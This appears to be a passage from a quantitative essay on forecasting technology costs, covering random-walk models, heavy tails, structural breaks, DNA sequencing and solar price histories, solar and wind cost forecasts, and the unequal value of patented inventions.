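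The dataset that Baumgärtner and Farmer compiled has about 20,000 values from 65 countries for solar power and 68 for onshore wind. It is far larger than the Santa Fe collection, but its national figures would not be independent observations in a tail estimate, because their model uses a single global cost for solar modules and national differences in the remaining investment cost disappear over roughly five to seven years. A change of supplier can also cause jumps in national data. Chinese wind turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones, so a country that switched completely in one year would record a log change of about −1.1 in turbine cost without any new technology.

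Production is another possible source of heavy-tailed changes. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (Zadourian, 2024) extends the theory of cumulative production from narrow Gaussian shocks to arbitrary distributions, because many real processes are not Gaussian. Under Wright's law, though, even an extreme year of production has a limited effect on cost. If a year's output adds 20% to cumulative production instead of the usual 10%, the log change in cost goes from −0.03 to −0.06, assuming an exponent of 0.32. Heavy-tailed production would therefore cause large jumps in cost only when past production is small compared with a single year's output, as it is for a young technology.

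### What the published numbers rule out

The limit on standardized values also means that no deviation in a series can exceed K(n − 1)/√n, so the published volatility and length of each series, with its drift, give the largest yearly fall it could contain. Styrene has a volatility of 0.05 and 14 changes, so its largest possible deviation is about 0.17. Adding the drift of 0.07 gives a maximum fall of about 0.24, or 22%.

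The same calculation for all 53 technologies shows that the cost of 47 of them never halved in a single year. The cost of the other six might have. These are transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes, DNA sequencing and solar modules. The calculation also rules out a tenfold fall in one year for every technology except DNA sequencing and DRAM.

This rules out sudden collapses in the recorded costs of most of these products, but not heavy tails. For a chemical with a drift of −0.07 and a volatility of 0.06, a halving of cost in one year would be a shock of about ten standard deviations. Under a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a fall that large happens in about one year in 4,800. The 574 yearly changes in the chemical series would then include about 0.1 halvings on average, so none would be expected whether the changes are Gaussian or heavy-tailed.

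Counting changes near the middle of the distribution is a more promising test. The six longest series have 262 changes in total. If shocks are Gaussian, about 100 of these should be within half a standard deviation of the drift, with a standard error of 8. The expected number is about 133 for a Laplace distribution and about 144 for a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom. Anyone can make this count from the public copy of the data. A count well above 100 would be strong evidence against Gaussian shocks of constant volatility, though the cause could be volatility that changed over time rather than heavy-tailed shocks. For a Student t with 7 degrees of freedom, the expected number is about 112, too close to the Gaussian figure to distinguish with these series.

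## Random shocks or structural breaks?

The same extreme values can come from heavy-tailed shocks, volatility that changes over time, or other lasting changes in the process. The cause matters most when forecasting the years after an extreme value.

The table compares a large shock in a random walk with the three kinds of structural break.

| Event | Yearly log changes | Effect on later forecasts |
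|---|---|---|
| Large shock | One extreme value | None, if they start from the latest cost |
| Level shift | One extreme value | None, if they start from the latest cost |
| Slope change | A different average from then on | The old drift gives the wrong cost, by more each year |
| Volatility change | A different spread from then on | The old error margins are too narrow or too wide |

In a random walk, a large shock and a level shift produce identical data. They differ only in origin: the shock is a rare draw from the usual distribution, while the level shift is a one-off event from outside it. Distinguishing them requires knowing how heavy the distribution's tail is, which can seldom be estimated from a short series. In a trend-stationary model they are easy to tell apart, because a level shift persists long after an ordinary deviation would have faded.

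A slope change is hard to notice at first. Solar modules have a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so if the drift became −0.20, the expected change in the first year would be only two thirds of a standard deviation from the old average. A volatility change also takes years to detect. With eight yearly changes on each side of the break, an observed doubling of the volatility is only just significant at the 5% level, and the usual test gives many false positives when shocks have heavy tails.

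### Why a broken trend looks like a random walk

A series has a unit root if its shocks never fade, as in a random walk. The standard test, by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, fits a straight trend and estimates how much of each deviation from it survives into the next year. If nearly all of it survives, the test cannot reject a random walk. Pierre Perron explained in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) that this can mislead because a stable trend with a single break gives the same result.

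Suppose the logarithm of a cost falls by 0.10 a year for 20 years and then stays flat for another 20. Each year also has a random deviation that lasts only that year, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single straight line fitted to all 40 years falls by 0.05 a year, and the true path lies 0.5 above it at both ends and 0.5 below it in the middle. Deviations from this line therefore keep the same sign for 10 or 20 years at a time, and the test estimates that more than 95% of each one carries over to the next year. The test does not reject a random walk, even though no shock in the series is permanent. Its statistic is close to −1, and rejection requires about −3.5 or lower.

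The yearly changes are misleading too. A temporary deviation raises one change and lowers the next, which gives neighbouring changes a covariance of −0.0025. But neighbouring years also share the same drift, either −0.10 or zero, which adds about +0.0025 and cancels this effect. θ is therefore near zero, as in a simple random walk, and would be positive if the deviations were smaller. So the mostly positive values of θ in the cost data count against a single fixed trend line, but not against one that bends.

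Good forecasts from the random walk don't settle the question either. Ten years after the bend, the old trend line is too low by a factor of 2.7, but a forecaster who starts from the latest cost and averages the last five changes has already adapted to the new trend. The random walk can therefore be the most accurate model in hindcasting because it recovers quickly from breaks, even if ordinary shocks are temporary.

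Perron allowed for one break in American economic series, at the crash of 1929 or the oil price rise of 1973, and could then reject the random walk for most of them. His critics objected that he had picked the dates with hindsight. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews instead estimated the date from the data and found weaker evidence against the random walk. The same objection applies to anyone who sees a bend in a cost curve and then tests for a break in that year.

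### What a break test needs

Jushan Bai and Perron developed the most widely used tests for several breaks at unknown dates. Their method tries every possible set of dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared deviations from the average of each segment. For k changes of drift in n yearly changes, the test statistic is

F = [(S₀ − S) / k] / [S / (n − k − 1)]

Here S₀ is the sum of squares without breaks and S is the sum with them. Searching over many dates makes a high F more likely by chance, so the threshold must be higher. For one break, the 5% threshold is about 8.6, compared with about 4 in a long series when the date is known in advance.

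The method has requirements that short cost series rarely meet. Each segment needs a minimum length, often 15% of the sample, which is only two or three changes in a series of 15. The thresholds come from theory for long series. The deviations within a segment must not accumulate, so if costs follow a random walk, one has to test the yearly changes rather than the costs. A shift in the cost level then affects only one yearly change, which is too few to form a segment.

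The length of series needed to detect a break depends on the ratio of the volatility to the size of the break. The difference between the average of the n changes before a break and the average of the n changes after it has a standard error of K√(2/n). The table shows how many changes are needed on each side for a complete stop in progress to reach the 5% threshold on average. Even with that many changes, the test would miss the break about half the time.

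| Technology | Drift before the stop | Volatility | Changes per side, date known | Changes per side, date unknown | Changes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chemical | −0.07 | 0.08 | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 17 | 39 | 33 |

Autocorrelation makes the averages noisier, which raises the required numbers by about 50% when θ is 0.25. In a series of 15 or 20 yearly values, a test can therefore detect only breaks that are very large compared with the volatility, so a negative result is weak evidence that no break occurred.

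### DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing has the clearest candidate for a structural break in the collection. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs since 2001 at the sequencing centres it funds, and Farmer and Lafond took their series from its table. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio, includes a longer version of the series, up to May 2022, and the centres' cumulative output.

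The cost per genome fell from $7,147,571 in October 2007 to $342,502 in October 2008, by a factor of 20.9. The log change is −3.04. The six yearly changes before it average −0.43, so the year brought about seven years of progress. (These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which would change each yearly value by only about 0.02.)

How unusual the year looks depends on the volatility estimate. The six earlier changes have a standard deviation of 0.18, and the fall was 14.4 standard deviations beyond the earlier drift. All 12 changes from 2001 to 2013 have a mean of −0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.83, which puts the same fall only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. The 2.7 understates how unusual the fall was, because the fall contributes about two thirds of the sum of squared deviations used to calculate the 0.83, and because no value in a series of 12 can be more than 3.2 standard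 deviations from the mean.

The first figure overstates how unlikely the fall was, because six changes give a poor estimate of volatility. With the Student t correction, the chance of such a fall is about 1 in 48,000. With the five-year window of Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, it is about 1 in 6,800. Their 53 series allow 684 one-year forecasts, so even with independent Gaussian shocks and no breaks, about one such collection in ten would contain a fall this extreme. The size of the fall alone is therefore strong but not overwhelming evidence of a break.

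The history of the technology is more convincing. Until October 2007, the table gives the cost of Sanger sequencing, the method behind the Human Genome Project. From January 2008, it gives the cost of "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments in parallel. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that NHGRI often collected data on new platforms before they went into production. Part of the suddenness may therefore come from when the accounts switched methods.

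The product changed as well. NHGRI calculates the cost of a genome by multiplying the cost of a megabase (a million bases) of raw sequence by the 3,000 megabases in a human genome and by the coverage, the number of times the machines have to read each part. Sanger machines read 500 to 600 bases at a time, and NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for them. The new machines mostly read 75 to 150, so it assumed 10-fold coverage in January 2008 and 30-fold from April. The cost per megabase fell by a factor of 104 in the year, or nearly 11 years of progress. For a whole genome, the higher coverage reduces this to a factor of 21. The figures since 2008 also assume that a reference genome is available to help order the fragments, which is an easier task than the earlier figures describe.

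The changes after 2008 suggest that the drift itself shifted. After a single large shock or a level shift, log cost should have gone back to falling by about 0.43 a year. Instead, the next three log changes were −1.58, −0.88 and −1.32, each at least twice the old drift. Carry-over from the 2008 shock could explain the first of these, but in Farmer and Lafond's model it lasts only one year. A rise in volatility alone would also explain them poorly, since all four changes from 2008 to 2011 were steeper declines than the old average.

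The quarterly figures also show a slope change, with faster progress for more than two years. In each of the ten reports from January 2008 to April 2010, the cost was at least 30% lower than in the previous report. The largest fall in the earlier reports was 29%. The 21-fold drop was made up of four falls of similar size, by factors of 2.3, 2.3, 1.8 and 2.2.

Formal tests on the yearly data give conflicting results. A test for one break in the 12 changes has a maximum F of 3.1, well below the threshold of 8.6, because the slow years after 2011 cancel much of the difference between the two halves. A test for two breaks reaches 11.6, above its threshold of about 7.2, but it isolates a segment of only two changes (2008 and 2009), and a threshold derived for long series is hardly reliable here. A researcher who tests for one break and stops when the result is not significant would conclude that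 the drift was constant.

### The slowdown and a second jump

The fast period ended around 2011. The table divides the record into six periods. Its last column shows the fall an experience curve would predict from the centres' cumulative output, using the exponent of 0.73 that fits the years before 2008.

| Period | Cost fell by a factor of | Average yearly log change | Cumulative output grew by a factor of | Predicted fall in cost |
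|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | 13.3 | −0.43 | 35 | 13.3 (fitted) |
| October 2007 to October 2008 | 20.9 | −3.04 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| October 2008 to October 2011 | 44 | −1.26 | 150 | 39 |
| October 2011 to October 2014 | 1.4 | −0.10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| October 2014 to October 2015 | 4.6 | −1.53 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | 2.2 | −0.12 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

The 2015 drop in cost equaled about 15 years of progress at the rate of the previous three years, so by that measure it was a bigger jump than the one in 2008. Most of it came between the April and July reports, when the cost fell from $4,211 to $1,363. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute it to a new system, the HiSeq X Ten, which used much the same chemistry but ran many instruments in parallel. Afterwards the cost fell at nearly the same slow rate as before. This pattern fits a level shift, but a single extreme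 shock in a random walk would look the same.

Another apparent jump, later in the table, is almost certainly a mistake. The cost per genome for May 2016 is listed as $4,046, about three times the figures before and after it, but the cost per megabase for the same month implies about $1,170.

The record is simpler when measured against output. The predicted and actual falls in cost are close for 2008 to 2011 (39 and 44) and, with the last three periods combined, for 2011 to 2022 (15 and 14). On this reading, there was one level shift in 2008, when the cost fell almost six times further than experience predicted, but the slope never changed. The very fast years afterwards were ordinary progress for an industry whose output was growing rapidly.

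There are good reasons to doubt this reading. The fit is poor within the last decade, with too little progress before 2015, too much in that year and too little after it. The output figures also leave out everything that laboratories elsewhere produced and everything before 2001. If the true starting total was twice as large, the exponent rises to about 0.9, and the curve then predicts a 90-fold fall for 2008 to 2011 instead of a 39-fold one. Most importantly, the centres probably produced more sequence mainly because it had become cheaper, rather than the reverse, since NHGRI's yearly sequencing budget fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020.

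A random walk with one drift and one volatility fits the calendar record worst. Reproducing the extreme years requires a volatility of 0.83, which would make six years as calm as 2001 to 2007 very unlikely. A model with changing slopes fits far better, but it must estimate two break dates and three drifts from 12 yearly changes. It also would have helped a forecaster in 2007 or 2011 only if something besides the cost series gave warning of the change. In 2007, the new machines already on the market gave such a warning.

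### Trends that reversed, returned or accelerated

Coal power shows a slope change from falling to rising costs. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed American costs from 1882 to 2006. The construction cost per kilowatt of capacity fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. They attribute the reversal at least partly to pollution controls, so some of the extra cost paid for a cleaner product. Farmer and Lafond cite this work but place the reversal around 1980, which shows that the date of a break can be uncertain by a decade even with a century of data and a complete reversal.

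The efficiency of coal plants also stopped improving, because it reached a limit that engineers could calculate. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. This share rose more than tenfold in 80 years and has since stayed at 32% to 34%. The steam cycle of a typical modern plant has a theoretical limit of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other parts leave about 70% of that, or 32%. A purely statistical forecast would have extended the old trend past this limit. The price of coal has fluctuated for 130 years without any trend, as expected of a traded commodity. A single product can therefore combine a random walk, a trend that reversed and a trend that reached its limit.

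Solar module prices stopped falling for several years in the early 2000s and later returned to their trend. A structural break isn't necessary to explain this. With a volatility of 0.15, the shocks accumulated over five years have a standard deviation of 0.34. Five years without progress would put the price 0.50 above the trend, which is only 1.5 standard deviations. However, the estimate of 0.15 partly reflects that episode, which Farmer and Lafond note increases the variance of their forecast.

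The price's return to the trend is easier to explain with a trend-stationary model, which predicts such catching up, than with a random walk, in which nothing makes up for lost progress. The return makes sense if a shortage of materials had held prices above costs that were still falling. But the estimated θ for the whole solar series is 0.05, close to a simple random walk, so one episode of catching up is weak evidence that all shocks to solar prices fade.

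Wars help separate the effects of experience and time on costs because they change production for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War. They attribute roughly half the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a time trend that would have continued anyway. With a Wright exponent of 0.32, a product whose cumulative production grows by 10% a year gets about 3% cheaper each year. If cumulative production doubles every year, the annual fall is about 20%. On a plot of cost against time, this looks like a change in slope, although the relation between cost and experience has stayed the same. When production falls back to normal, so does the slope, and no test on the cost series alone could predict that.

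The pace of improvement in information technology has increased over the long run. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six measures of how well people can store, transmit and process information, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant exponential rate for all six. Farmer and Lafond conclude from such studies that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

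Gradual acceleration is easy to mistake for a break. Suppose the yearly improvement of a technology rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.50 over 80 years, with a volatility of 0.24. In any 16-year stretch, the average yearly improvement in the two halves differs by only 0.04, with a standard error of 0.12, so the pace looks constant. Over the full 80 years, the halves differ by 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.05. A break test would then indicate a sudden change somewhere in the middle, even though the pace rose steadily throughout. It is similarly hard to tell whether the suspected break in AI trends is a sudden change or gradual acceleration.

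### How rare breaks escape the averages

Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes change and say that their data contain several clear examples. They did not model these breaks, but their hindcasts include their effects, because a break enlarges the errors of forecasts made before it. They conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to make forecasting impossible.

Farmer and Lafond's main evidence is that errors shrink as the estimation window grows to 16 past changes, roughly as they should with constant parameters. The pattern continues up to 35, where only five technologies are left: milk, transistors, DRAM, magnesium and aluminium. The way errors grow with the forecast horizon is also consistent with constant parameters. A drift that wanders from year to year can make squared errors grow faster than the square of the horizon. Farmer and Lafond had thought some effect of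 this kind quite plausible before they looked, but they found no strong support for it.

This is good evidence against frequent breaks, but it says much less about rare ones. Suppose each technology has a yearly chance λ of a slope change of size δ. If the slope changed j years ago, a window of m changes still contains m − j from before the break, and the estimated drift is wrong by δ(m − j)/m. Averaged over all possible dates, the squared error in the drift is approximately

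K²/m + λδ²m/3

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The best window is (K/δ)√(3/λ). If the drift shifts by as much as the volatility once in 200 years, the best window is about 24 years, so errors would still fall as the window lengthened to 16 years. For a typical chemical, whose drift is about as large as its volatility, such a shift could end progress, and 949 yearly changes would include about five such shifts.

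With a window of 16, these breaks would raise the variance of a ten-year forecast error from about 16K² to 21K². Only six of the 53 series are long enough for any such forecast, so an increase of this size could easily be due to chance.

The DNA series has the clearest break in the collection, but it has no influence on the results for long windows. Farmer and Lafond used a series only if it was at least two years longer than the window, so the DNA series, with 13 yearly values, drops out at a window of 12. With a window of five, it provides 7 of the 684 one-year forecasts. The forecast made in October 2007 has a squared normalized error of about 167, while the simple random walk predicts an average of 2.4. That forecast adds about 0.24 to the average across all 684, which could explain part of the unusually large errors at one year.

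The end of the fast period barely shows up in the normalized errors. In October 2011, the average of the last five changes implied a cost of about $1,800 a year later, but the actual cost was $6,618. The window still included the 2008 jump, which had raised the estimated volatility from 0.20 to 1.00. A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 3.6 therefore counts as an error of only 1.3 times the estimated volatility, which is ordinary.

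## How forecasts from these distributions have turned out

Forecasting future years is a stricter test than hindcasting, because researchers who hindcast already have all the data when they choose a model. Farmer and Lafond made such a forecast for solar modules, using prices up to 2013. Eleven more years of prices are now available, and newer forecasts for solar and wind power use the same method.

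### The 2013 forecast for solar modules

The forecast starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt. All 33 past changes give a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and the forecast uses the higher carry-over value, θ = 0.63. Farmer and Lafond's error formula then gives a standard deviation for the log price of 0.53 after six years, 0.77 after 11 and 1.03 after 17. The table converts the results into 2013 dollars per watt.

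| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Chance of a price no lower than in 2013 | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.45 | $0.16 to $1.27 | 13% | about $0.34 |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.24 | 8% | $0.15 to $0.25 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% | not yet known |

The 5% for 2030 matches the figure Farmer and Lafond published. The top of the range hardly falls between 2019 and 2030, because the growing uncertainty almost cancels the expected progress.

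The closest continuation of their data is Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2026), which covers 1975 to 2024 in constant dollars. Volewica's *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026), a blog post based on this series, puts the 2024 price at 0.2% of the 1975 price. Gapminder, an educational foundation that republishes the series, lists the 1975 price as $115.28 in 2021 dollars. Because the 0.2% is rounded, these figures give a range of $0.17 to $0.29 for the 2024 price in 2021 dollars. US prices in general rose about 17% between 2013 and 2021, so the range in 2013 dollars is $0.15 to $0.25, with a central value of $0.20.

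A price of $0.20 is 0.4 standard deviations below the forecast median, at about the 34th percentile. The ends of the range are at the 21st and 45th percentiles. Module prices therefore fell somewhat faster than Farmer and Lafond expected, but well within the forecast's ordinary spread. The 2019 price, from an older chart, Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, is at about the 31st percentile. It adds little independent evidence because the two forecasts share their first six years.

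The comparison isn't exact, because the series changes source. Our World in Data uses Farmer and Lafond's prices only for 2004 to 2009. From 2010 it uses benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe, reported by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Prices can differ between sources. For 2013, the US Energy Information Administration's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2005-2015* gives $0.75, while Farmer and Lafond give $0.82. A gap of that size would move the 2024 result by only 0.12 standard deviations.

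The outcome also can't show which value of θ is right. With θ = 0, the standard deviation after 11 years would be 0.57 instead of 0.77, and the price would be 0.6 standard deviations below the median, which is equally unremarkable.

The length of the window mattered much more. In the EIA figures, the average price fell from $3.49 a watt in 2008 to $0.75 in 2013, or by 0.32 a year in log terms after inflation. A forecast from only those five annual changes, the number used in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, would have had a median of about two cents a watt for 2024. The actual price was about nine times as high. By the approximate error formula, the forecast missed by about three estimated standard deviations, which had a chance of roughly 1 in 60. The 33-year window did better because it averaged this steep fall with slower periods, including the plateau of the 2000s.

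### The price collapse of 2023

One year in the test period, 2023, came close to an extreme event. TaiyangNews' *502 GW Global Solar PV Module Shipments In 2023* reports, citing an industry roadmap, that crystalline silicon module prices fell by almost 50% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023. That is a log change of almost −0.69, equal to nearly seven years of progress at the old drift.

If yearly averaging lowered the recorded volatility by the usual amount, the true volatility is about 0.18 and the fall was 3.2 standard deviations beyond the drift. The chance of a fall that large in any one year is about 1 in 1,500 under a Gaussian and about 1 in 180 under a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom.

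Taken alone, this favours the heavy tail by a factor of eight or nine. But 2023 draws attention because it was the most extreme of 11 years, and under the Gaussian the chance of at least one such fall in 11 years is about 0.7%. The fall was also in price, and production costs probably did not halve. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* mentions plans by the Chinese industry association to cut module production, which suggests that manufacturers were making more than they could sell at a profit.

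The fall would look ordinary in yearly averages. If the price was steady in 2022, halved at a constant rate during 2023 and was steady again in 2024, the averages would show two log changes of about −0.35, each only 1.6 standard deviations beyond the drift. Prices had also risen during and after the Covid pandemic, so part of the fall reversed an earlier shock. According to Volewica, the 2024 price was 70% of the 2020 price, a log change of −0.36 over four years, compared with the −0.40 that the 2013 drift predicts.

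### National costs of solar and wind power

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the cost of electricity instead of the price of equipment. They use the levelized cost, which spreads everything an owner pays over the electricity that a plant generates in its lifetime:

levelized cost = (I · C + O) / Y

Here I is the investment per kilowatt of capacity, C is the share of that investment that investors recover each year, O is the yearly operating cost and Y is the electricity generated per kilowatt in a year. The investment consists of the module or turbine and the "balance of system", which covers all other equipment, installation and permits. The collection includes 669 national values of the levelized cost of solar power and 1,002 of wind power, mostly from richer countries.

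Baumgärtner and Farmer chose Moore's law for their main forecast because it is simple and needs no scenario for future production. The choice matters only if production growth slows, which they expect because solar and wind would otherwise supply all useful energy by about 2036. Under Moore's law, the median cost of solar power falls to about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law with plausible slower growth, it falls to $12 to $15. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

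The forecast for wind power has a cost floor. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the average balance-of-system cost has not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. If both trends continue, wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and level off near $35. Solar power shows no such floor because its module and balance-of-system costs have both fallen by 12% a year.

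A floor of this kind makes a forecast with constant drift wrong even without an unusual shock. Suppose a cost of 100 consists of two equal parts, one falling by 4% a year and the other constant. The total falls by 2% a year at first. Extending that rate for 25 years gives about 61, but the true cost is about 68, and the gap keeps growing. The wind floor is an extrapolation, though, not a physical limit, and a cheaper way to install large turbines would lower it.

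To test calibration, Baumgärtner and Farmer fitted their models to five-year windows, forecast the later years and found the percentile of each outcome in its forecast distribution. Turbine costs tended to come out lower than forecast. This bias stayed within the 95% band from 500 simulated datasets except between the 50th and 60th percentiles, where it was just outside. For solar balance-of-system costs, they tested forecasts of how far each country's costs would be from the global average. The percentiles were close to what the model predicts, but this test takes the true global average as known.

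The forecasts of the global averages were not tested, because any test on two short series would be meaningless. The module forecasts rely on earlier tests by Farmer, Lafond and their colleagues for validation.

Having many countries helps less than one might expect. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate the effective number of independent series as

N* = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the yearly changes. N* equals the number of countries if they all have equal variance and move independently, and 1 if they all move together. For solar balance-of-system costs in 42 countries, the paper gives N* as five in one place and nine in another. Subtracting the global average raises it to 15. For wind, 59 national series are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, or 22 after the same subtraction.

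For anyone interested in jumps, the treatment of extreme values is the weakest part. Levelized costs calculated from national averages do not exactly match the reported ones, and the log differences follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance. Records of individual American solar plants suggest that data errors cause most of the extremes, since a few large plants have implausibly low costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore discard differences above 20%, roughly the outer tenth at each end, and fit a Gaussian to the rest. This is reasonable for a median forecast, but if the discarded values were genuine, removing them would shrink the standard deviation of even a true Gaussian by about a third and leave no information about the tails.

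The forecasts also hold the cost of capital constant. If investors in a solar plant with a 25-year life demand a return of 8% instead of 5%, the levelized cost rises by about 28%, which offsets roughly two years of progress. Interest rates rose sharply after 2022, so shocks of this kind are realistic, but the forecast ranges leave them out.

### Experts and energy models

The usual alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts. Farmer and Lafond cite a bad precedent in forecasts of American nuclear power costs, which for several decades were too low by roughly a factor of three. For solar power, they found that individual experts gave narrower ranges than their model, although the two forecasts covered different costs. They also cite a 2008 survey that asked experts for the chance that modules would cost less than $0.30 a watt in 2030. They found the answers broadly comparable with their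 model's forecast of about 75%. The price was probably already below $0.30 a watt by 2024.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts with model-based ones in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite this work and the earlier hindcasts as evidence that Moore's and Wright's laws give better forecasts than several alternatives.

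Baumgärtner and Farmer write that integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate, used to overestimate the future costs of renewables substantially, while forecasts based on time series did quite well. They cite Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, for the success of time series forecasts, and report that outcomes have typically stayed within the 95% ranges of Farmer and Lafond's method. This is reassuring about the direction of the forecasts, but ranges that are much too wide would also contain nearly every outcome.

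The gap between the two kinds of forecast has since narrowed. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts for 2040 with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models. For solar, 85% of the scenarios have a higher investment cost than their median forecast, and none is below their 15th percentile. Much of this difference comes from outdated starting points. Many scenarios overstate today's costs, and some have less solar capacity in 2040 than already exists. Once the starting costs are corrected, most scenarios agree well with the median. They still vary less than the probabilistic forecast, so a planner who treats the spread of scenarios as a margin of error will be overconfident. We can't yet tell which spread is better, because the forecasts are for 2040.

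### Calibration in the middle and in the tails

The solar outcome supports the forecast's median and general width, and the tests on turbines and national costs gave similar results. However, these tests have limited power to detect inaccurate ranges. Even if ten independent outcomes all fell within their 95% forecast ranges, that would be consistent with true coverage as low as 74% at the usual 5% significance level. Solar modules, solar installation and wind turbines also share suppliers, policies and materials, so ten forecasts for them provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

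Even if exactly 95% of outcomes fell within the 95% range, that would be almost no evidence about the shape of the tails. The range that holds 95.0% of outcomes under a Gaussian holds 95.7% under a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. Telling these two percentages apart would take several thousand independent outcomes.

Estimating the probability of rare jumps by counting them directly takes a similar amount of data. A jump with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 independent technology-years. Eleven years without a given kind of jump are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly probability as high as 24%.

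## Why single inventions are so unequal and yearly progress is not

Counting rare jumps directly takes thousands of technology-years of data, but economists have estimated the value of well over a million inventions. These values are extremely unequal, with the most valuable tenth of inventions usually accounting for more than half of the total. Yet 47 of the 53 improving technologies never halved in cost in a single year, although if progress consists of inventions, costs might be expected to stay flat in most years and collapse when a great invention arrives. Both findings can be true because the values of inventions add up in dollars, while improvements in performance multiply.

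### Surveys, royalties and share prices

Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, asked West German and American patent holders what their inventions were worth. They chose German patents filed in 1977 on which the holders had paid renewal fees for the full term. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared the survey data with royalties, start-up investments and drug profits. The table shows their results.

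| Data | Number of cases | Share of value in the top 10% | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents of German origin | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patents of US origin | 222 | 81% to 85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent royalties | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Royalties at six US universities, by year | 350 to 466 | 91.5% to 93% | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| Venture-backed start-ups, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
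| Technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of the early 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The lower the tail exponent, the heavier the tail. Scherer and colleagues fitted the exponents only to the most valuable cases in each sample. In a true power law with an exponent of 1 or less, the average never settles as the sample grows, because each new record is large enough to shift it again. Only the drug samples have exponents above 1, and those samples may understate the inequality, since the profit estimates assume the same margin for bestsellers as for other drugs. The exponent of 0.87 for German patents has a standard error of roughly 0.14, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

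Because single inventions are so unequal, spreading money over many projects reduces risk much less than usual. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) conclude that returns still vary substantially even in large portfolios, and that governments should judge research programmes by their few big successes.

The survey left out patents that lapsed early. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1999) reports that those patents received significantly fewer citations than patents renewed to full term. They were probably worth less too, so the values of all patents are probably even more unequal than those in the table.

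Stock prices provide a much larger sample. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimated the value of 1,801,879 patents granted to listed American firms between 1926 and 2010. For each patent, they took the firm's share return over the three days starting on the grant day, minus the market's return. They attributed only about 1.5% of the variance in these returns to patents and filtered out the rest as noise. They then multiplied the filtered return by the firm's market value and divided the result among all the patents the firm received that day. Finally, they scaled it up by a factor of 2.27, because investors had already put the chance of the grant at about 56%. In 1982 dollars, the median patent is worth $3.2 million, the average patent $10.4 million, and the top 1% more than $121 million each.

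*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) measures the technical importance of patents rather than their monetary value. It compares the wording of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010, giving more weight to terms that were rare in earlier patents. A patent scores highly if it resembles the patents of the following ten years much more than those of the previous five. The paper calls the top 10% breakthroughs.

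This measure works reasonably well. It ranks about 250 historically famous patents at the 74th percentile on average, compared with the 54th when ranked by citations. But it places pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom 20%. It is also of little use for studying the tail of the distribution, because breakthroughs are by definition a tenth of all patents and a similarity score has no natural unit of progress.

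### Log-normal or power law

A variable is log-normal if its logarithm is Gaussian. Values become approximately log-normal when many independent random factors multiply, which economists call a Gibrat process. Harhoff and colleagues found that the log-normal fitted their patent values better than the Pareto distribution (the standard power law) or the more flexible Singh–Maddala distribution.

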